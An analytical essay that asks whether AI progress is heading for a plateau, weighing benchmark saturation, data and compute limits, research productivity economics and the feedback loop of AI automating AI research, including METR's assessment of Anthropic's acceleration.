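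ECI scores can also be a very poor guide to the length of tasks that models can complete outside the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts ECI scores into time horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models of 1 September 2026. OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work imply about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. Much of that gap comes from the conversion, because the 80% figure for GPT-6 on METR's tasks was only 70 minutes, though that is still about six times OpenAI's internal figure. Some of the internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

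Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tested six models on real office tasks that its own staff do. None of them met its standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of the ECI. Models with higher ECI scores would probably come closer, but nobody knows how high a score they would need to meet the standard.

### Why test scores flatten

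Two papers from the end of 2025 inferred from flattening test scores that progress was running out. Both use versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) calculates that the best MMLU score rose by 16.1 points in 2021 but only 3.6 in 2025, while annual research and development spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) fits an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. The curve levels off near 95%, and at the largest scales ten times the computing power adds only a point or two.

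Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% have to flatten as models improve. The table applies the ECI's formula, with a test slope α of 1, to a model that gains one unit of capability at each step.

| Capability minus difficulty | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Gain in points | – | 23 | 23 | 15 | 7 | 3 |

The model improves at a constant pace, yet its last gain in score is about an eighth of its first. Errors in the questions or answer key flatten the scores further, since even a perfect model then scores below 100%. Counting the mistakes that disappear is more informative. A model that goes from 44% to 60% gains 16 points and eliminates 29% of its mistakes, while one that goes from 89% to 92.6% gains only 3.6 points but eliminates 33%.

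Shukla's curve also rests on only two anchor models, and it uses 0.34 as the exponent for computing power, although in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula that number is the exponent for model size. Shukla uses 90% on MMLU-Pro as a stand-in for AGI, but the curve reaches 90% at the same computing power that Shukla assigns to Claude 4.1, which would mean that AGI had more or less arrived in 2025. More likely, MMLU-Pro had stopped being a useful test of the best models.

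Scores on ARC-AGI-3 and AutomationBench, harder tests with plenty of room for improvement, rose steeply during 2026. If general capability had reached a limit, those scores would have stalled too.

Both papers are more convincing about cost. El Louadi's spending figures come largely from firms that track investment in start-ups, so they include much besides training. But when scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, each equal gain does multiply the cost. Suppose a training run costs $500 million and the developer improves nothing except its size. A run that scores 15 points higher would cost $5 billion, one that scores 30 points higher would cost $50 billion, and one that scores 45 points higher would cost $500 billion, all for a single model. For this reason, Shukla may well be right that scale alone will not reach AGI.

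However, no laboratory relies on scale alone. If budgets were frozen, effective compute would still grow enough to add about 10 ECI points a year by Genewein and colleagues' figures, or about 5 in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Those rates are two thirds and one third of the recent pace. Even 5 may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms help most at large scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would eventually add nothing unless computing power also grew.

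### The supply of human text

More computing power helps less without more training data. If model size and text grow in equal proportion, ten times the computing power needs about 3.2 times as much text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. The true figure could be three times lower or higher. The paper projects that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032.

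Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Training on twenty times as much text would use the whole stock and match a 400-fold increase in computing power, which takes a little under four years at fivefold growth a year. Many developers run out sooner than this rule suggests because they train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to operate.

The shortage changes the scaling law in a simple way. In Hoffmann and colleagues' full formula, model size N and the amount of text D each have their own term:

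L(N, D) = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

A and B are fitted constants. If D stops growing, the last term stops shrinking and becomes part of the floor. A larger model still lowers the loss, but only towards that higher floor. This could produce the declining proportional returns that a lasting plateau would require.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Cunningham and colleagues cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, the stock of data will last longer than a token count suggests. They also cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, much of the past gain came from filtering out bad text, which a developer can do only once. Laboratories can also pay experts to write new material, but they publish so little about their spending on data that outsiders cannot tell how much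 this helps or what it costs.

### Synthetic data

Developers can have a model write its own training material, for example by rephrasing a textbook in several ways or working through thousands of variations on a maths problem. This mainly requires computing power, so developers can use a plentiful resource to produce scarce training data.

Training a model on its own text has limited value because that text contains the model's mistakes and mostly what it already knows. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) showed that if each generation of models learns only from the output of the last, rare facts and unusual phrasings disappear first and quality then breaks down. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that this breakdown does not occur if developers keep the human text and add the synthetic text to it. But to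 learn something new, the model also needs outside information about which of its outputs are right, which a proof checker or a set of software tests can supply.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses such checks to train a model. The model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. This method needs no human text, and developers can keep making the tasks harder as the model improves. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to it. The method is harder to apply to tasks whose results nobody can check quickly.

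Reinforcement learning also uses computing power inefficiently. In pretraining, a model gets a correction at every token, whereas an attempt at a task that runs for hours may yield only a pass or a fail. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts must make about a thousand to get one success to learn from. If it always fails or always succeeds, it learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty, each with a reliable checker. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI could eventually help to build these tasks, but that researchers are only beginning to learn how to make good ones.

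Part of the recent speed may come from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning. A laboratory that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold while raising the total by only half. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can grow no faster than total training compute. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, written early in 2026, therefore predicts that growth in the time horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027, from about tenfold a year back towards the threefold pace of the years before 2024. The mechanism is sound, but the timing of the slowdown is hard to predict because laboratories have published few scaling laws for reinforcement learning.

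### Extra computation at answer time

A developer can also use more computing power on each answer without changing the model, by letting it reason longer or make many attempts and choose the best. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study of this trade-off to estimate that gaining one ECI point this way takes about 16% to 35% more computing power per answer. Because these increases compound, matching the 15-point gain from a tenfold larger training run would take roughly 10 to 90 times as much computing power per answer. They warn that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks.

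A developer pays for training once but pays for computation every time the model answers. At the low end of that range, a developer with a $500 million training run could either spend another $4.5 billion to make the run ten times larger or spend ten times as much on each answer. If an answer now costs one cent, the second option adds nine cents per answer, so the larger run becomes cheaper after 50 billion answers, or fifty for each of a billion users. For a few very valuable problems, extra computation at answer time costs much less than a larger training run.

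This suggests that a national effort could reach impressive results on selected problems well before it could afford the same quality for everyday work. Longer reasoning also cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and a thousand attempts are of little use without a way to identify a good one.

### METR's November 2026 update

The newest evidence on whether all these inputs together still produce gains comes from METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. As before, it measured a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. The older tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so the update adds tasks that would take a person far longer and some that are more open-ended.

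*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon still doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slowdown, but it had not appeared by November. If the pace held, the time horizon would reach a working month in a little over seven months. At the older rate of doubling every seven months, starting from 12 hours, it would have taken more than two years.

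Results were much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

The update is good evidence that returns on tasks with a clear answer had not collapsed by late 2026. It cannot show how much of the gain came from computing power, because developers were also improving their algorithms and expanding reinforcement learning. Returns to computing power could therefore have already started to fall, with the other gains hiding the decline.

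Measurement is getting harder because the models have become too capable for the existing tests. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes the problem with its older tasks in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Few of them were very long, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at so many of the older tasks that its estimated time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. New long tasks help, but having people complete them is slow and expensive, and open-ended tasks also need expert graders.

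The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that has not been tested.

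These errors make a plateau harder to spot early. The interval for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, or about thirteen months of progress at the current pace. Averaging over several models narrows the interval, but a real slowdown could still go unnoticed for months while governments and companies kept committing money based on the old trend.

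## What more researchers buy

National efforts also spend money on people, whose main job is to find better algorithms. The economist Charles Jones published a simple model of research in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

new ideas per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and A is algorithmic efficiency, so "new ideas" means the yearly increase in A. The exponent λ measures losses from duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles a year's progress when λ is 1, and less than doubles it when λ is below 1. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff could raise efficiency by the same percentage every year, but when β is above 0, that percentage shrinks as A grows. β has the same role in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of a compute slowdown, which used this equation with experiments in place of people.

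Take λ = β = 1. A then drops out of the right-hand side, and the yearly increase depends only on the number of researchers. Suppose research effort triples each year and efficiency triples with it. After five years, efficiency is 3^5 = 243 times its starting level. If effort stays frozen at its starting level instead, efficiency keeps rising by the same amount each year, which is ln 3, or about 1.1 times the original level:

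A after five years = 1 + 5 × ln 3 ≈ 6.5

If training compute stays fixed, Cunningham and colleagues' slope implies that the growing effort gains about 36 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in five years, while the frozen effort gains 12. The frozen effort gains only 4 more in the next five years. In this model, a fixed staff keeps making progress, but its results look more and more like a plateau.

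A single burst of hiring also gives a country only a short lead. If a country doubled its researchers once and then only matched its rivals' growth, it would end up with twice their efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, that puts it about seven and a half months ahead, provided nobody copies its work.

### Evidence from older fields

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known study of whether research gets harder. It defines research productivity as a field's rate of improvement divided by its number of researchers. To count researchers, it divides research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, so a less talented recruit on a lower salary counts for less.

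The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues (2017) found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, and about as fast for research on reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell by about 10% a year in the average company studied. For the American economy as a whole, it has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold while growth did not speed up.

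The exact numbers depend on what one counts. The chip figure ranges from 8 to 26 across industry-wide measures of spending, and it reaches 347 for Intel alone. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the economy-wide data and could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on American productivity. The two series rise together so closely that 66 years of data are worth only about three for estimating λ and β separately. They think similar doubts apply to the other fields. It is hard to believe that chips would have improved without chip researchers, though, so the direction of the finding seems more reliable than the rates.

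Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips are now tens of millions of times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, so the next doubling unsurprisingly takes more people than the first did. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. For AI, exponential growth is the right standard, because each equal gain on the ECI requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor.

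### How AI research compares

Output eventually grows λ/β times as fast as research effort, as in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast. The table compares this ratio across fields. The ratio for chips comes from Bloom and colleagues' growth rates of 35% a year for chip density and 6.8% for research effort. The ratio for AI is a rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year.

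| Field | λ/β | Eventual effect of tripling research effort |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.25 to 0.32 | Productivity rises 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | Efficiency rises 2.5-fold |
| AI training algorithms | about 1 | Efficiency rises threefold |
| Chip density | about 5 | Density rises more than 200-fold |

Chips look surprisingly good in this comparison. Research productivity fell 18-fold, but research effort had to grow by only about 7% a year to keep Moore's law going, and the industry sustained that growth for more than four decades. The comparison is loose because the ratio depends on the units of output, and a chip with ten times the transistors isn't ten times as useful. The Stockfish estimate also uses the number of tests that developers run each day, so it measures experiments more than people.

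AI has needed much faster growth in effort than the chip industry. If efficiency grows at a constant rate while effort triples every year, research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls by two thirds a year. Effort in AI would then grow 18-fold, as it did in the chip industry, in about two years and eight months. Genewein and colleagues expect ideas to get harder to find in AI, as elsewhere, but they cannot tell whether this has already begun to slow the field.

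Laboratories cannot keep adding human staff at this pace for long. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that tripled its staff every year would need 243,000 after five years and 59 million after ten. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), so most new recruits have to come from other fields. If growth in total AI research effort slowed to 5% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by only about 5% a year too, unless AI systems took over much of the research.

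Many of the researchers who were easiest to recruit into AI have already moved. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, followed 3.7 million computer scientists and found that 54% of their switches between subfields were into AI. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% in 2017 to more than 55% in 2025, so it can no longer double.

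### Crowding

Researchers working at the same time often try the same things, which lowers λ. In the Stockfish data λ is about 0.39, so doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by only about 31% at first. Bloom and colleagues assume no such losses in their main results, partly because their count of researchers already adjusts for falling talent. They expect less duplication when a field grows gradually than when it doubles in a year, but AI laboratories have been at least doubling their staff every year.

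A larger field also gives each researcher more to read. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who either advance knowledge or catch up with what others have found. As their number grows, knowledge advances faster and each researcher has to catch up more often. Each new member therefore still speeds up the community's progress, but by less than the one before. The model provides an alternative explanation for part of Bloom and colleagues' result, since output per researcher can fall even if ideas are no harder to find.

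Lu and colleagues think crowding also makes the next breakthrough less likely. They analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025, and found that attention to topics became much more concentrated after the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017. They also counted the ideas in use, treating each noun that kept appearing in abstracts as one idea. The count rose to a new high after each breakthrough and then fell, modestly after the image-recognition model AlexNet (2012) and severely after the Transformer. Structural biology went through a similar cycle.

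Nouns in abstracts are a crude measure of ideas, and published papers leave out whatever laboratories keep secret. Lu and colleagues also consider the years since 2022 too few for a firm conclusion about large language models. Algorithmic efficiency kept improving while researchers' attention narrowed, so the narrowing has not yet done visible harm. The narrowing would matter most if the present method fell short of AGI, because fewer people would be working on alternatives.

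### Researchers without chips

The Jones model counts only people, but an AI researcher also needs computing power to test ideas. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use a formula with both:

output ∝ K^0.2 × L^0.8

In the formula, K is computing power and L is the number of researchers. Doubling the researchers raises output by 74%, while doubling the computing power raises it by only 15%. The formula explains why AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing resources doubled every two, a pattern that puzzled Douglas and Verstyuk. Scores on machine-learning benchmarks rose considerably faster than papers and patents.

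Douglas and Verstyuk based the high return to labour on the share of income that American research firms pay their staff, not on AI data. That share equals the elasticity of output with respect to labour if markets are competitive and firms choose the most profitable mix of people and equipment. AI laboratories have a very different mix. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. By the same reasoning, the elasticity is about 0.33, so doubling the staff raises output by only 26%. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also gives computing power about two thirds of the weight, which cuts the estimated return to research labour about threefold, to below 1.

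Both calculations assume that researchers can replace computing power to a moderate degree. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which a firm raises its computing power per employee when pay rises by one percent relative to the price of computing. An elasticity above 1 means that researchers and computing power are substitutes, so a firm can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other, while an elasticity below 1 means that they are complements, so a shortage of one limits the gains from adding more of the other.

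The first model counts all the computing power available for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to pay, and firms bought so much more of it per employee that the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second model counts how many experiments a firm can run at nearly the size of its best models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. The second estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

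The table compares two countries that train equally large models, one of which has ten times as many researchers as its rival and a tenth of the computing power. It gives that country's research effort as a multiple of the rival's, assuming the formula weights researchers and computing power equally. It includes a milder case, with an elasticity of 0.83, from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

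| Elasticity of substitution | Ten times the researchers, a tenth of the computing power | Unlimited researchers, equal computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (first model) | 3.5 | No limit |
| 1 | 1 | No limit |
| 0.83 (Forethought's case) | 0.6 | About 30 |
| 0 (second model) | 0.1 | 1 |

If the first model is right, a country with plenty of talent but few chips could overtake its rival by hiring more researchers, and export controls would do much less to hold China back. If the second is right, most of that country's researchers would be waiting for machines, and the money would be better spent on chips. In Forethought's case, the country would fall somewhat behind but could still gain a lot from more researchers.

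We cannot tell from the data which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. The staff counts include people who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu estimated some of the pay from job advertisements. They also assume that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not change the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it shifted over the years, both models' estimates could be wrong, and the second model's could be badly wrong.

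### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

A country short of chips could run its experiments on smaller models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson says a key question is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, the country could do useful research with few chips.

The most detailed evidence is discouraging for that strategy. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind a previously estimated 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and measured how much computing power each one saved. Most saved less than half the computing power, and all the tested improvements combined made small models less than ten times more efficient.

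The large gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One was the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as computing power increases. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the budgets of 2023, the gap is 352-fold. The other change was Hoffmann and colleagues' new balance between model size and training text, which is worth another 3.7-fold. Together, the two changes make up 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues can account for. This conflicts with Genewein and colleagues' view that most of the gains came from many small changes.

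For a developer with very little computing power, the same decade of research may have brought only about a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over ten years. An invention that greatly helps a large model may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small one, so a laboratory with few chips could try the right idea and reject it. This supports Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which researchers need experiments near the size of the best AI models.

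Some of the progress credited to researchers may really come from larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same algorithms. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but does not grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If much of the threefold yearly gain is of this kind, the return to research effort is lower than the table of fields suggests.

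These results involve a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by commercial standards. The 352-fold figure is sensitive to how well LSTMs improve with scale, and few people have tried to optimize large ones. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became important, and does not test better training data, which may account for most of the progress, as Millidge argues and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests. A country with good researchers and few chips may be able to do more to improve data, since filtering text and writing good tasks need less computing power than training large models.

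### Whether a few people matter most

If two changes produced most of the measured gains, a few exceptional researchers might contribute more than thousands of competent ones. The Transformer paper had eight authors, and Hoffmann and colleagues' study had 22. A laboratory without a comparable idea might add a thousand engineers and gain only the small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

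There is little direct evidence on how much differences in researchers' talent matter. Douglas and Verstyuk measure staff by headcount, and Whitfill and Wu treat all staff as equally able. Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment accounts for differences in talent only as far as pay reflects them. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish their staff numbers by seniority and role, which would at least let economists treat senior researchers as a separate input.

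A rare idea doesn't prove that only a rare person could have had it. Other researchers might have found the Transformer a year or two later. It is also hard to know in advance whom to hire, since Lu and colleagues find that neither citation patterns nor peer reviews reliably identify the work that will start the next cycle. Having more researchers may therefore help by giving a country more chances. If one researcher in a thousand has an idea as important as the Transformer, a country with 10,000 researchers can expect to have about ten such people, though it may not know who they are.

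Exceptional researchers also need computing power. A brilliant team with a few dozen chips could not have trained the hundreds of models that Hoffmann and colleagues' result relied on. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, so every country could use it, but those with the most computing power gained the most. A small country that hired the researchers behind the next such idea would have an advantage only while it kept the idea secret and could afford to test it at scale.

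## Whether AI can overcome diminishing returns by doing the research

The strongest objection to the claim is that AI can do the research itself. A laboratory can't triple its human staff every year for long, but it can run more copies of a capable model as soon as it has the chips. The leading laboratories employ thousands of people, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. The estimate assumes that AI reaches expert level at research and costs about as much to run as it does now.

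AI already does some AI research and development. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The amount of code produced is a poor measure of research, however. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

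If AI keeps taking over research, the shortage of human researchers may stop mattering. But ideas would still get harder to find, so each improvement in AI would have to add enough research effort to produce the next one.

### When progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour or computing power. It depends on a loop: more research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of three terms is greater than one:

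return to research × capability response × research gain > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from the Jones model, and Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. The capability response is the slope of 6.5 that links the ECI to training compute. They use the same slope for algorithms because they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute.

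The research gain is the proportion by which one more ECI point raises research effort. Nobody has measured it well, so Cunningham and colleagues work out how large it would have to be:

research gain > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each additional ECI point must therefore raise research effort by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

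The reported gains are smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when studies did not yet clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gives

ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9% per point. The product of the three terms is then 0.56. To reach the threshold, the 16 points would have had to raise research effort almost twelvefold.

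A product below one still speeds up progress. Suppose a laboratory doubles its research effort. Algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles too, which adds 4.5 ECI points. At 9% per point, the better models raise research effort by another 48%, which adds 2.5 points, and each later round adds less. The gains total about 10 points, or 2.3 times the first gain. In general, a loop with product p multiplies the original gain by 1/(1 − p).

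The table applies this to the earlier example of a laboratory whose research staff and computing power stay fixed after efficiency has been tripling every year.

| Research gain per ECI point | Product of the three terms | ECI points gained in years 1–5 | ECI points gained in years 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI does no research) | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| 9% | 0.56 | 18 | 8 |
| 15% | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 20% | 1.3 | No limit | – |

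In the last row, the formula reaches infinity after about three years, so some other limit would apply before then. The second row matters more for the claim. At the reported gain, AI would make a plateau less severe but would not prevent it, because progress would still slow once the numbers of people and chips stopped growing.

### How firm these numbers are

Small changes to the inputs move the result across the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also cite a recent estimate of tenfold for the whole process of building a model. With research effort still tripling, the tenfold figure would raise the return to research to ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, so the reported 9% would be enough. But if research effort has really been growing fivefold a year because laboratories now run so many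 AI agents, the return falls to 0.68 and the threshold rises to 23%.

The fourfold gain is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from staff estimating their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their gain at 1.4-fold to twofold, and a twofold gain over 16 points is about 4% per point. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

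The average may also understate the current gain if the gain has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues think it has, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the gain per point started at zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and rose steadily. To average 9%, it would have to reach about 17% by Opus 4.8, which is above the threshold. If the true total gain was twofold, the gain per point would reach only 9%. So the September calculation suggests that the loop was too weak over the period as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence about the loop's current strength.

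### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop depends on AI getting better at AI research, which is only one of many things AGI would have to do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. AI could keep getting faster at improving its own training code while its ability to run a shop or manage a hospital ward improved slowly.

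Suppose the narrow loop has a product of 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1% rise in efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains. When λ and β are both 1, the net effect is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below one, progress in broad capabilities slows despite the acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

One reason to expect this is that an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether it got better. Chan and colleagues point out that advances in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier or more expensive tests. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to reach mathematics, software and other work that a computer can check. The capabilities of late-2026 models already follow this narrow pattern.

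A country could therefore have a self-sustaining acceleration and still fall short of AGI. But a narrow system optimizing only for higher benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples while in use, which would help it with almost everything.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence of how strong the loop is now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of released and unreleased models. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR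 is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could plausibly be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In METR's main measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

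When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Estimates based only on public models could therefore understate the acceleration.

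METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this estimate very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

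Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to disclose the redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

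The 1.9 figure is also not fully independent of Anthropic's own view. The company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same document and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

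### Whether it changes the September calculation

METR's figure is a measured change in the pace of progress, so it offers a way to estimate the strength of the loop without asking staff how productive they feel. If a loop with product p eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − p), then a speed-up of S implies

p = 1 − 1/S

The table applies this to METR's estimates. It assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up, except in the 1.7 row, which assumes that AI caused 80% of the gain in the main estimate.

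| Speed-up | Implied product of the three terms | How many times stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 0.09 | 11 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| 1.7 (80% of the gain) | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 0.64 | 1.6 |

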